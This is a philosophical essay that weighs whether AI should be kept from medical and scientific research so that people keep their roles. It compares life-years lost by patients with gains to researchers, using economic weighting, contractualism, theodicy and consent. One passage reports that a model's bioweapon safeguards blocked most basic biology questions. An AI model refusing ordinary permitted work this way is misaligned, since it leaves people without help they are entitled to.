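Even a strong distinction between doing and allowing harm would not justify restraint in the main example. If harm that we allow matters only a tenth as much as harm that we do, the 25 million DALYs from delaying the cancer treatment would count as 2.5 million, still almost three times the 0.9 million QALYs that researchers gain. The discount also applies only to the blame or duty of those who hold back, and does not reduce the years of life that patients lose.

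The distinction matters less when the people who bear the losses also get the benefits. If they knowingly give up some of their own health for work they value, they aren't harming anyone else, and how much they should give up is largely up to them. The table shows roughly how much loss each argument could justify in that case.

| Argument | Restraint it best supports | Cost it can bear |
|---|---|---|
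| Achievement | Leaving people hard problems, preferably ones that nobody is dying of | Several weeks of life or more for people who care most about the work, but very little where other hard problems would do |
| Steering one's own life | Not managing people's personal choices | Whatever people freely accept for themselves, but no withholding of treatments they could refuse |
| Self-government | Time for a public decision that people can later reverse | About a day of healthy life per person for a year's debate over one cancer treatment |
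| Skill to check AI | Regular practice without AI and independent checks of its results | Perhaps a tenth of researchers' time, with little or no delay for patients |
| Power to say no | Keeping people necessary throughout the economy and government | Up to six weeks of life per person per year of delay, if that year lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by at least 0.3 percentage points |

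## Recalculating when those who pay are not those who keep the roles

Fewer than two people in every thousand are researchers, and most of those who would die during a delay have never worked in a laboratory. The calculation so far has assumed that the people who bear the loss are also the people who keep the work, so it now has to list the groups separately before adding anything up.

### Who keeps the roles

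*The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) reports 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023. That is about 12 million worldwide, compared with the 9 million used in the earlier comparison. With 12 million, researchers would gain 1.2 million QALYs instead of 0.9 million, and patients would lose about 21 times as much as researchers gain, instead of 28 times. The calculations below still use 9 million so that the results stay comparable.

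About 41% of researchers work in Europe and Northern America, and another 41% in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people but less than 1% of the world's researchers. It has 88 researchers per million people, compared with 4,358 in Europe and Northern America.

Health research is just as lopsided. High-income countries have 400 health researchers per million people and low-income countries have 7, according to WHO's *Health researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants, by income group* (2025), though only 83 countries supplied data. Low-income countries receive 0.2% of the research grants from major international funders, according to WHO's *Global Observatory on Health R&D*. Rich countries fund research on diseases that mainly affect poorer ones, but nearly all of that money goes to their own institutions, Ravelo (2025) reports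 in *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*.

Clinicians would also keep roles if they, rather than AI, diagnosed patients. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) finds 36.5 doctors per 10,000 people in high-income countries and 3.8 in the least developed group. It also estimates that the world needs 7.1 million more doctors to reach a moderate standard of care. In a district without a doctor, holding back an AI that diagnoses patients would protect almost no roles. Officials are harder to assign to rich or poor countries because every government has them, but many of those who decide on research budgets and foreign aid work in richer countries.

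### Who pays

Karlsson, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *Global Disparities in Premature Mortality*, calculated that in 2019 the chance of dying before age 70 was 52% in sub-Saharan Africa and 15% in Western Europe and Canada. The African figure matches that of the best-performing country in 1916. Many people in sub-Saharan Africa already have jobs, but not ones that restraint would protect. According to the United Nations' *Statistical Annex I and II* (2026), 40.1% of the region's employed people lived on less than $3.00 a day in 2025, compared with 7.9% worldwide.

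Who loses when AI holds back depends on what it would have delivered, and it is not always the poor. Langselius, Rumgay and colleagues (2026), in *Avoidable deaths through the primary prevention, early detection, and curative treatment*, expected 9.4 million of the people diagnosed with cancer in 2022 to die within five years. Known ways of preventing, detecting and treating cancer could have averted 4.5 million of those deaths, and cervical and breast cancer made up an especially large share of these avoidable deaths in less developed countries. A new drug would matter most to the other 4.9 million people, many of whom live in rich or middle-income countries. If AI held back from work on malaria instead, those who lose would mostly be African children.

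Some people belong to both groups, since researchers also get cancer. The table divides up the loss from a one-year delay to the cancer treatment described earlier, on the assumption that researchers die of cancer at the world's average rate. The treatment would save 1 million people a year and give each of them 25 more years of life.

| Group | Number of people | Gain per person | Loss per person | Total for the group |
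|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who don't need the treatment | 9 million | 0.1 QALYs | None | +0.9 million |
| Researchers it would have saved | 1,100 | 0.1 QALYs | 25 years | −27,000 |
| Other people it would have saved | 999,000 | None | 25 years | −25 million |
| Everyone else | 8.2 billion | None | None | 0 |

About 1,100 researchers would die so that they and their colleagues could keep the work. But a researcher who doesn't know whether she will fall ill gains 36 days of healthy life from the role and loses about one day from the added risk of cancer, so restraint benefits her if she thinks only of herself. If she cares about thirty-odd other people as much as she does about herself, restraint is no longer worthwhile, because each of them also loses a day.

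### Adding up the same losses in different ways

To compare methods on a smaller example, suppose a year of restraint lets 1,000 researchers in a rich country keep work worth 0.1 QALYs to each of them. In a poor country, 100 patients die who would otherwise each have lived another ten healthy years. The researchers earn $50,000 a year and the patients $1,000.

If every life-year counts equally, restraint gains 100 life-years and loses 1,000, so it does ten times as much harm as good.

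An unweighted sum of dollars can give the opposite answer. Economists often value a benefit by *willingness to pay*, the amount its recipients would give up to have it. Suppose a researcher earns $100,000 a year, a patient earns $2,000, and each values a healthy year at twice their annual income. The researchers' gain is then worth $10 million and the patients' loss $2 million. The health effects are the same, but restraint now appears worthwhile because the calculation values a poor person's year of life at a fiftieth of a rich person's.

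This kind of reversal happens whenever the income gap is larger than the gap in life-years. Here researchers earn fifty times as much as patients, and patients lose only ten times as many years as researchers gain. In the main cancer example, patients lose 28 times what researchers gain, so if researchers earn $50,000, patients would have to live on less than about $1,800 a year on average for the result to reverse. The average person worldwide consumes about $8,000 a year, and many cancer patients have more than that. Using willingness to pay could therefore reverse the result for malaria, but probably not for cancer.

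*Distributional weights* correct for income by counting a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. A common formula is

$$w = \left(\frac{y}{y_0}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $y$ is the person's income, $y_0$ is a reference income, here the researchers' $50,000, and $\varepsilon$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for $\varepsilon$ and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.0, a patient's dollar counts fifty times as much as a researcher's, which raises the loss from $2 million to $100 million. The ratio of loss to gain is ten again, exactly as it was in life-years. At 1.5 the loss is about $700 million. Restraint passes only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.4, which means that an extra dollar is worth less than five times as much to a patient as to a researcher who earns fifty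 times as much.

Bostrom describes two reasons to give $100 to a poor person instead of a rich one. The poor person usually benefits more, and would have the stronger claim even if both benefited equally, because they are worse off overall. Income weights account for the first reason, and *prioritarian weights* add the second. A prioritarian might count each of the patients' life-years double, which makes the loss 2,000 against a gain of 100.

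Using several of these corrections at once can count poverty twice. If we already count every life-year equally, multiplying the patients' years by fifty would treat one year of a patient's life as worth fifty years of a researcher's. American guidance from 2023 avoided this by exempting deaths from its income weights, since federal agencies already value every life in the country at the same amount.

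Governments disagree about whether to use such weights. The US Food and Drug Administration carried out the first weighted analysis to appear in the government's official journal in 2024, and the Trump administration withdrew the guidance behind it in 2025, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). In Britain, the new edition of the Treasury's Green Book encourages the use of weights more strongly, a change that Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes.

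Many specialists oppose these weights, including all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, who signed a letter against the American proposal. One objection is that cash helps the poor more efficiently. With the American weights, an agency could justify spending over four times what a poor family's house is worth to protect it from a flood, even though the family would rather have the money. This is a good argument for flood protection cases, and it might apply to some of the poverty that restraint leaves in place. But cash wouldn't help the 100 patients, because nobody has developed the treatment they need.

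Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, points out that nobody can objectively compare one person's well-being with another's, so choosing the weights takes judgement. The weights don't always count against restraint. The least developed countries have about 10 community health workers per 10,000 people, far more than rich countries do, and many earn very little. If AI threatened their work, and holding it back would delay a minor treatment for wealthy people, the same weights would favour holding back.

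### Whether the gainers could repay the losers

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that seemed to avoid comparing people's welfare. A change passes the *compensation test* if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do so.

Suppose a million people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and nobody knows which 100 will die. Ten years of life are worth $20,000 to each of them, so each would want about $2 to accept the risk. The researchers could pay everyone for a total of $2 million and keep $8 million of their $10 million gain, so restraint passes the compensation test.

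Now suppose doctors identify the 100 patients. Most of them would refuse any sum, because they couldn't use the money once they were dead. A few might accept a payment for their children, but that would compensate the children, not the patients. The researchers can't offer enough, so restraint fails, even though the same 100 people die whether or not doctors identify them.

The philosopher John Broome made this objection in 1978, arguing that not knowing who will die can't make the deaths acceptable. Defenders of the test can reply that people routinely take small risks for money, as roofers do, and that someone content with $2 paid in advance has no complaint. That reply is fair if the researchers actually pay. But the test requires only that they could pay, and once the deaths have happened, the people they owe are gone. In a real delay, many of the people harmed would also have a diagnosis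 already, so nobody could treat their risk as tiny.

The test can also favor whatever is already happening. If AI is already working on the treatment, the researchers can't pay the known patients enough to accept restraint, so under the test the work should go on. If AI is already holding back, the patients would have to pay the researchers $10 million to accept AI doing the work. Even if each patient pledged ten years' income, they would raise only $1 million, so restraint should continue. A donor could change that result by paying the $10 million. For 1,000 life-years, that is $10,000 each, less than many rich countries spend to gain a healthy year for their own patients.

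| Method | Gain to researchers | Loss to patients | Does restraint pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years, counted equally | 100 | 1,000 | No |
| Life-years, with patients' years counted double | 100 | 2,000 | No |
| Willingness to pay, unweighted | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Willingness to pay, weighted with $\varepsilon = 1$ | $10 million | $100 million | No |
| Compensation, before anyone knows who will die | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
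| Compensation, once the patients are known | $10 million | No sum is enough | No |

Leaving progress to people passes the cost-benefit test only if the method values patients' lives by what they can afford. Counting life-years equally seems better for comparing groups this far apart in income, but it doesn't settle whether anyone may trade one person's life for another's benefit.

### Who should want AI sooner

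People differ in age and health as well as income. Bostrom's main results assume that everyone has 40 years left, but he adds that the best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. The old and the sick may not survive a long wait. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. So all of them should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable.

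By his formula, people with different life expectancies should want to wait for very different lengths of time. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, someone with ten years left about four months, and someone with two years left not at all. The best wait is also shorter if life would be much better after the launch. At a 3% discount rate, it falls from about 11 years to less than five for a person with 40 years left if life would be five times as good.

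A planner who gives priority to the worse off will choose a shorter wait. If half the population has ten years left and half has 60, the wait that maximizes total life expectancy, without discounting, is 4.2 years. It falls to 2.4 years if the planner gives double weight to the interests of those with ten years left.

These waits make the launch safer. When a wait only preserves agency, the burden is unequal under the formula from the earlier adaptation. At a 3% discount rate, a person with ten years left loses 3.2 life-years for each year of waiting, while a person with 60 years left loses 0.5.

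Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so their youth is not a reason to expect them to prefer a longer wait. His conclusion depends on poor people getting the treatments. If a treatment always reached Niger twenty years after it reached Boston, a five-year delay would still make people in Niger wait five years longer, but many of today's old people there would miss the treatment even without the delay.

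### How to count a long life

Giving priority to the worse off requires a view about who is worse off, and length of life complicates that. Bostrom considers four ways to take length of life into account.

| What makes someone worse off | Whose interests get more weight | Effect on the best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the sick | Shorter |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Pushes towards longer |
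| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, people around 80 most of all; in poor countries it is unclear | Shorter in rich countries |
| Dying before about seventy | The young | Longer |

In rich countries, people around 80 can expect the shortest lives in total because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people will. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern harder to predict.

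Bostrom rejects the idea that people are better off simply for having lived longer so far. He imagines that there is only one dose of a treatment for a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. Both will die at 30 without it, and either would live to 50 with it. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to the dose just for having lived fewer years.

On the fourth view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person has had a full life after about seventy years, and more years add little. This makes the best wait considerably longer. It removes much of the benefit of a successful launch, since most of the 1,400 years would come after the first seventy, although a better quality of life would still count. It also gives priority to the young, who haven't yet had their seventy years and could lose them if the launch killed everyone.

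Bostrom thinks people who see life as complete by seventy are confusing old age with the things that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness and dependence on others. He sees no reason why life should lose its value after that age if medicine restored people's health and their friends lived on too. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who would decide for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. A year later, the survivors were even less willing to trade time for health. The survivors may have been the patients keenest to live, but the original answers alone are hard to reconcile with the idea that people that old have had enough of life.

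Still, the view has some intuitive support. Suppose one dose could give ten healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 75-year-old, both of whom will otherwise die this year. Most people would probably choose the 20-year-old. Bostrom's example doesn't test this intuition because both of his patients would die at the same age. Bioethicists call the idea *fair innings*. It holds that the older person has already had a fair share of life, without claiming that ten more years would be worth little to them. Comparing the total years each person has lived also favors the 20-year-old, so we can accept the intuition without believing that a life is complete at seventy.

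The philosopher Bernard Williams made a different argument in 1973, using a character in a play who has been 42 for three hundred years and is so bored that she refuses to go on living. Her problem isn't frailty, so Bostrom's reply doesn't answer it. But her story suggests a limit of centuries, which would weaken the case for speed much less than a limit of seventy years.

The full cup view also supports the case for agency less than the case for safety, because a cancer drug that has passed its trials doesn't threaten the young. It does reduce the loss, however. If half of the million people the treatment would save are over seventy, and the rest would otherwise die at 57 on average, only 13 years count for each of the younger half. The loss falls from 25 million years to 6.5 million, which is still about seven times what the researchers gain. For malaria the view changes very little, since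 a child who dies at two loses 68 of the seventy years that count.

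## Deciding whether some people may be made to pay for others' roles

Suppose everyone would be a little happier if humans rather than AI developed medicine. If a one-year delay to the cancer treatment gave each of the world's 8.2 billion people a benefit equal to two extra days of healthy life, the total gain would be about 45 million years, while patients would lose 25 million. Counting every life-year equally would therefore favor the delay, even though a million people would each lose 25 years so that everyone else could gain the equivalent of two days.

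Many people think this would be wrong whatever the total. If they are right, a favourable sum is not enough to justify restraint.

### One injured man and a World Cup match

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon invented the best-known case of this kind, which Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a match that a large audience is watching and that will last another hour. His injury won't get worse if he waits, but Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once, however many people are watching.

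Scanlon based his answer on *contractualism*, his theory that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People may object only to how a principle would affect their own lives, and they have to consider what their objection would mean for others. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he compared objections one pair at a time. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football and can't add the other viewers' disappointment.

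Comparing people's claims only in pairs makes numbers irrelevant even when they should matter. If a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or five on another, none of the five has a stronger claim than the one. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now calls his ban on adding up different people's claims a mistake. He thinks that equal reasons balance each other. If a rescuer can save either four people or three, the reasons of three people in the larger group balance those of the three in the smaller one. Nothing balances the fourth person's reason, so the rescuer should save the four.

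Scanlon still thinks the rescuers should free Jones, but he now considers what the station owes its viewers as well as how little each of them would lose. The station has led them to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it. That is a good reason to schedule routine maintenance for a quiet hour, but no reason to leave a man in agony, so even a billion viewers' expectations don't add up to a case against the rescue. Scanlon admits that deciding which reasons count is a moral judgement, and that he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many small burdens outweigh a few large ones.

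The billions of people who would take pride in a human cure are in much the same position as the viewers. Scanlon's theory requires people to object on their own behalf, and nobody can object to losing two days' worth of pride as strongly as a patient can object to losing 25 years. A defender of restraint might answer that human science, like a great cathedral, has value whether or not anyone takes pride in it. But the theory rules out direct appeals to such values when we decide what people owe each other, as Munoz-Dardé (2019) explains in *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity*.

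Researchers have more to lose, and Scanlon's reply to the philosopher Derek Parfit gives them some support. In Parfit's case, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Most people think Grey may keep the organ. Scanlon agrees, because he judges a principle by what it would be like to live under it. If people had to give up an organ whenever someone else would benefit more, nobody could count on keeping their own, and White might soon have to give up the new one. A researcher could make the same argument about her life's work, since it is hard to plan a career that you must give up whenever a stranger would gain more.

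However, an AI that beats a researcher to a discovery doesn't take anything from her in the way a surgeon would take Grey's organ. She also needs the security of knowing that nobody is holding back a cure, because she might get cancer herself. And if researchers could delay treatments to protect their work, radiologists and pharmacists could ask for the same protection. Each person would then have at most one protected job, but would suffer from the delays that protected everyone else's.

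### Adding up only comparable losses

Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden even if one person died as a result, but wouldn't let anyone die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve (2014) proposes a principle to explain both judgements. On this principle, we should satisfy the greatest total of claims, giving stronger claims more weight, but count only those that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

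In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) suggests deciding whether a smaller loss counts against a stranger's death by asking whether the person facing that loss could permissibly avoid it instead of saving the stranger. Someone about to become paraplegic could permissibly use their own money to prevent it instead of saving a stranger, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Nobody could permissibly let a stranger die to avoid a day with a mild headache, so no number of such headaches can outweigh a death.

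Voorhoeve cites a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% gave exactly this pair of answers, and another 31% would save the life in both cases. Only 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death. The sample isn't representative, but the public has reacted similarly to a real policy. In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for the state's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. Their list put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis and caused an outcry.

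To apply the test to restraint, we need to know what each person would lose. The table uses the earlier figure of 0.1 QALYs a year for a research role and assumes that paraplegia lasts fifty years at a disability weight of about 0.3.

| Loss | Size for each person | Could they put it before a stranger's life? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraplegia | About 15 healthy years | Yes, according to Voorhoeve |
| A vocation, over a thirty-year career | About 3 healthy years | Arguably |
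| A vocation, for one year | About five weeks | Probably not |
| Pride in a human cure | A day or two | No |

It is uncertain whether some people may be made to bear a loss so that others can keep their careers. Few people think a musician has to become a banker and give away her salary, even if the money would save a stranger's life. This suggests people may put their vocation before a stranger's life, at least when saving that life would mean leaving the vocation. A few people might even prefer death to giving up their work. But a scientist who withheld a cure so that she could continue her search would seem monstrous. Unlike the musician, who only declines to make a sacrifice for a stranger, she would be keeping the cure from people who need it.

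In the cancer case, restraint isn't justified whether or not we count researchers' claims. Even if we give researchers the benefit of the doubt and count their claims, patients lose 28 times as much as researchers gain, because one patient dies for every nine researchers who keep their work for a year. Over a thirty-year career, that is more than three deaths per researcher. If we don't count their claims, there is no gain to researchers to weigh against these deaths.

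The same principle can favour restraint when AI would do little good for each person it helped. If AI would prevent only a mild headache for each of a billion people, and thousands of researchers would permanently lose their vocation, the headaches wouldn't count. Simply adding up everyone's gains and losses might instead favour using AI.

Voorhoeve's principle has the odd consequence that an option someone won't take can change their choice between two others, and several critics have used this against it. Suppose someone can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and the principle favours saving the billion. If they could also choose to save one person from death instead, the principle would favour saving the thousand from paraplegia, because a finger is too small a loss to count against a life.

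Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality sometimes works this way. You may live alone rather than give your spare room to an asylum seeker. But if you have promised the room to a friend, you may break the promise to take in the asylum seeker, though not just for privacy. So the promise rules out living alone even if you don't keep it. The example shows that this pattern can be reasonable, though a promise is a clearer reason for it than a stranger's illness. The cancer case doesn't depend on this dispute, because the researchers' interests are also outweighed if everyone's interests are simply added up.

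The philosopher Alastair Norcross raised a harder objection in the 1990s. He pointed out that almost everyone accepts high speed limits, even though lower ones would save lives and delay each driver only slightly. If small conveniences can outweigh deaths on the road, perhaps small amounts of pride can outweigh deaths from cancer.

One answer is that drivers accept a tiny risk in return for their own convenience, so the speed limit is good for each of them in advance. Some contractualists therefore judge a principle by people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. By that standard, everyone could accept a risk that shortens the average life by one day in return for pride worth two days of life. But, as with the compensation test, many of the people who would die already have a diagnosis, and others know they have inherited a high risk, so the delay is a very bad bargain for them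 even in advance.

### Suffering that gives others something to do

People who believe in a good and all-powerful God have long had to explain why God leaves diseases uncured. The philosopher Richard Swinburne's answer in *Is There a God?* (1996) closely resembles the case for restraint. He writes that a person's suffering gives them the chance to be brave and gives others the chance to help. It also lets society choose whether to pay for research into a cure. If God stepped in whenever the stakes were high, people would live in what Swinburne elsewhere calls a toy world, where their choices made little difference.

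Swinburne acknowledges that one person often suffers while another gets the chance to be responsible. He thinks being of use is a great good, even for someone who is of use by suffering. He also thinks God, unlike a stranger, has a right to permit such suffering, because God gave people their lives. He argues that a parent may similarly let a younger son suffer somewhat for the good of the boy's character and his brother's. But he thinks this right has limits, and that God must make sure each person's life is good on the whole, after death if necessary.

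Other philosophers of religion insist that the sufferer must benefit. Eleonore Stump argued in 1985 that a good God could allow someone to suffer only if the suffering led to a benefit for that person that God could not otherwise provide. She later added that when people suffer against their will, the benefit must be protection from something worse. Marilyn McCord Adams wrote about horrors so bad that they make people doubt whether their lives are worth living. She argued that a good God would have to make up for those horrors within each victim's own life, and that a better world for everyone else wouldn't be enough. Laura Ekstrom makes a similar demand, and in *God, Suffering, and the Value of Free Will* (2021) she questions whether free will is worth the suffering that comes with it.

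Doctors already follow something like Stump's principle. A surgeon may cut open an unconscious accident victim to save her life, but not to give a student practice. Restraint is closer to the second case, because the patient loses years of life and the researcher gets the benefit. Swinburne could reply that the patient has at least been of use. That may comfort someone who volunteers for a risky trial, but it seems to offer little to a patient whose only contribution was to stay ill while others looked for a drug that already existed.

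Yudkowsky raises a different objection to answers like Swinburne's. He argues that the world isn't well arranged even for people to become responsible or self-reliant. For example, someone who loses both legs in a crash caused by another driver has not had a useful lesson in self-reliance. We can imagine a more pleasant world that also challenges people in more worthwhile ways, which suggests that nobody designed this one for that purpose.

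The same criticism applies to leaving diseases uncured so that people have worthwhile problems to solve. Malaria mostly kills young children, and pancreatic cancer often kills within a year of diagnosis, which leaves patients little time to become braver or wiser. Someone designing challenges for talented adults would be unlikely to choose these diseases. Swinburne could reply that only serious harm creates serious responsibility, but that doesn't explain why the harm should fall so often on children.

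In both AI restraint and Swinburne's explanation, someone who could end a disease leaves it in place so that other people can do important work. Both face the same dilemma. If the AI stepped in before anyone died, the researchers' work would be only an exercise. If it didn't, their responsibility would be real, but only because patients would die when they failed.

Swinburne argues that God isn't simply using people, because God gave them their lives and so has a parent's rights over them, and because God can make up for their suffering after they die. Neither claim is true of an AI company and the patients it could help. The company is easier to defend in one respect, though, because it didn't create cancer, whereas God, if there is one, made a world in which cancer exists.

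If God leaves cancer in place so that society can decide whether to pay for a cure, then people who build an AI to find one are taking up that responsibility. Religious hospitals don't refuse antibiotics to preserve the chance to nurse people through infections. So someone could accept everything Swinburne says about God and still want AI to work on cancer at full speed.

### Consent to waiting

Patients could resolve the problem by agreeing to wait. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of cancer, may seem to have done so in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026). She hopes for delays in the kind of AI that Dario Amodei is trying to build. Amodei was her mentor when she was 20 and wanted to use AI to detect cancer. She was 35 when the article appeared, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks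 earlier. By the age of 40, one in four carriers of her mutation has had breast cancer, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother, who has the same mutation, got the disease at 45.

Pierson gives two main reasons. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because researchers can't experiment freely on patients and trials don't run at the speed of a computer. She also thinks AI is changing the rest of society faster than institutions can cope with. Her example is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Its safeguards against bioweapons at first blocked most basic biology questions, and within days a government order led the company to shut the model down entirely. AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) summarizes her wider worries as work, inequality, surveillance, warfare and meaning.

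The worry about meaning overlaps with the case for agency, but Pierson doesn't argue for leaving cancer research to people. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if a cure for cancer were its only result. She also thinks scientists make too little use of the AI they already have. Her doctoral students now describe their ideas in plain English and let AI do the rest, and she says only their imagination limits them. In her laboratory, at least, using AI seems to have increased people's agency.

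Her willingness to wait also applies only to herself. Another woman with the same mutation might have small children and want every possible year with them. If AI found a preventive drug tomorrow, Pierson could decline it without affecting that woman, but if a company withheld the drug because Pierson was willing to wait, the other woman couldn't choose to take it.

People often have to take a position that affects others who can't wait. A writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence wants AI to develop more slowly, although faster progress may be the best chance their grandparents, now in their nineties, have of living more than a few more years. One commenter reached the same view while his wife was dying. Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, criticizes the argument that slowing AI fills an "invisible graveyard" with people it could have saved. In Center for Humane Technology's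 *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, he asks whether AI could save them. Personal loss makes it hard to accuse these people of indifference, but it doesn't give them authority to accept the risk of waiting on behalf of other patients.

They are mainly concerned with safety, where the lack of consent also counts against speed. Another commenter on the blog compared AI to an aeroplane that everyone has to board and that has a real chance of crashing. Launching a dangerous AI exposes people to a risk they haven't accepted, while waiting leaves sick people without help they want. Nobody can let each person choose separately, which is much easier with a tested cancer drug because patients can refuse it.

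Even real consent to go without treatment has limits. In 1986, doctors were testing AZT, the first effective HIV drug, against a placebo. The volunteers had agreed that they might get the placebo so that researchers could learn how to help later patients. After 19 people on the placebo and one on AZT had died, the trial's monitors stopped it early, and patients on the placebo were offered AZT. If doctors won't hold volunteers to a placebo once a drug clearly works, it is hard to justify withholding effective treatment from people who never volunteered, for the sake of someone else's career.

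A majority might vote for restraint, and governments do force minorities to bear terrible burdens for everyone else, as when they conscript soldiers. But most people accept conscription only when the country is in danger, and they expect the burden to fall fairly. Voters who delayed a cancer treatment would be asking people with cancer to die early so that healthy people could keep their jobs or their pride. The result would show that restraint was popular, but it wouldn't answer the patients' objection, and some patients, such as children with malaria, couldn't vote.

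### Leaving isolated peoples alone

Governments already face a choice between a group's independence and its members' lives. More than a hundred Indigenous groups, most of them in the Amazon, live without regular contact with the outside world and without vaccines or antibiotics. In 1987, after contact had led to many deaths, Brazil ended its policy of seeking out such groups, and it now tries to keep outsiders off their land.

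The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill criticized such policies in *Protecting isolated tribes*, a 2015 editorial in *Science*. They doubted that small groups could survive in the long run while miners, loggers and drug traffickers moved into their forests. They also doubted that people would choose isolation if they understood the alternatives, since many hide for fear of attack. Because accidental contact can be disastrous, they proposed planned contact, with doctors who would stay long enough to treat the infections that follow.

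Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples' rights, called the proposal dangerous and replied that isolated groups do well where governments protect their land, and that outsiders have no right to decide for them. First contact has often killed half or more of a group within a few years, mostly through diseases such as flu and measles. The organization also feared that the editorial would help people who want the forests for logging and mining.

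This dispute is partly factual. If governments can't keep loggers out, isolated groups may catch outsiders' diseases without getting medical care, and Walker and Hill's proposal could save lives. If planned contact goes wrong as often as earlier attempts did, leaving people alone is safer. The dispute over independence is harder to settle, because a group that shoots arrows at visitors fairly clearly wants to be left alone, but may never have heard of a vaccine. Its children haven't chosen isolation, and some die of infections that a doctor could easily treat.

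Brazil's policy on isolated peoples is a much stronger case for holding back than the cancer example. The people whose independence is at stake are the ones who bear the risk, and visitors who bring help may also bring a disease that kills them. A cancer patient who asks for a tested drug is in nearly the opposite position. Withholding the drug to protect other people's roles would be closer to Brazil refusing medicine to a village that had asked for it so that the village's healers could keep their work.

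In 2014 a few members of an isolated group came out of the forest in Brazil, near the Peruvian border, and approached a village. They caught flu, and a Brazilian government medical team treated them.

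## Choosing which work to leave to people at the least cost

The case for holding AI back depends on whether sick people are waiting for the result, and it is weakest when they are. People who value agency could therefore choose which work to keep for themselves, and how. In the cancer example, the number of additional deaths ranges from almost none to millions, depending on how they do this.

### Letting people try first

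Under a "people first" rule, researchers get a fixed period to solve a problem before AI steps in. Suppose the period lasts $T$ years, researchers succeed within it with probability $p$, and when they do succeed it takes them $t$ years on average. If AI could have supplied the answer at once, the expected delay is

$$D = (1-p)\,T + p\,t$$

In the cancer example, the treatment would avert a million deaths a year. Researchers get one year to look for it and have a 20% chance of finding it, on average halfway through. The expected delay is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9 years, which would cause about 900,000 deaths. Since people find the treatment only one time in five, the rule would cause 4.5 million deaths for each treatment they find. Even if researchers were certain to succeed within the year, patients would still wait six months on average, and 500,000 would die.

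The rule causes fewer deaths if AI works during the researchers' year. If AI needs six months to find the treatment and starts only when the year is over, the rule causes about 825,000 deaths. If it starts at once and holds the result until the end of the year, the rule causes about 425,000. These figures assume that the treatment works. For an untested drug with the usual 6% chance of getting through trials, the 900,000 figure falls to 54,000 per drug.

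The same rule can apply to a conjecture about prime numbers that AI could prove today. Mathematicians get the same year and the same 20% chance of proving it, so the expected delay is again 0.9 years. The delay leads to deaths only in the unlikely case that medicine one day needs the proof. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the proof leads to something that saves 100,000 lives a year, and this also arrives 0.9 years late, the rule causes nine expected deaths. If the benefit is fifty years away, a 3% annual discount rate reduces that figure to about two.

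Waiting a year seems reasonable for some problems of this kind. The Fields medallists explain in their declaration, which Tao posted, that mathematicians often give students a problem mainly to develop their skills. An instant answer would defeat that purpose.

### Reserving a whole field

Some mathematicians want more than a year. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász reports and rejects calls to keep AI away from certain problems. He asks what we would think of cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks using AI but preferred to run the experiments themselves to gain understanding. Either the reserved problems don't matter to the public, and it is unclear why the public should pay for work on them, or keeping AI away from them withholds something valuable. But a problem can be worth funding for decades without being so urgent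 that one more year matters.

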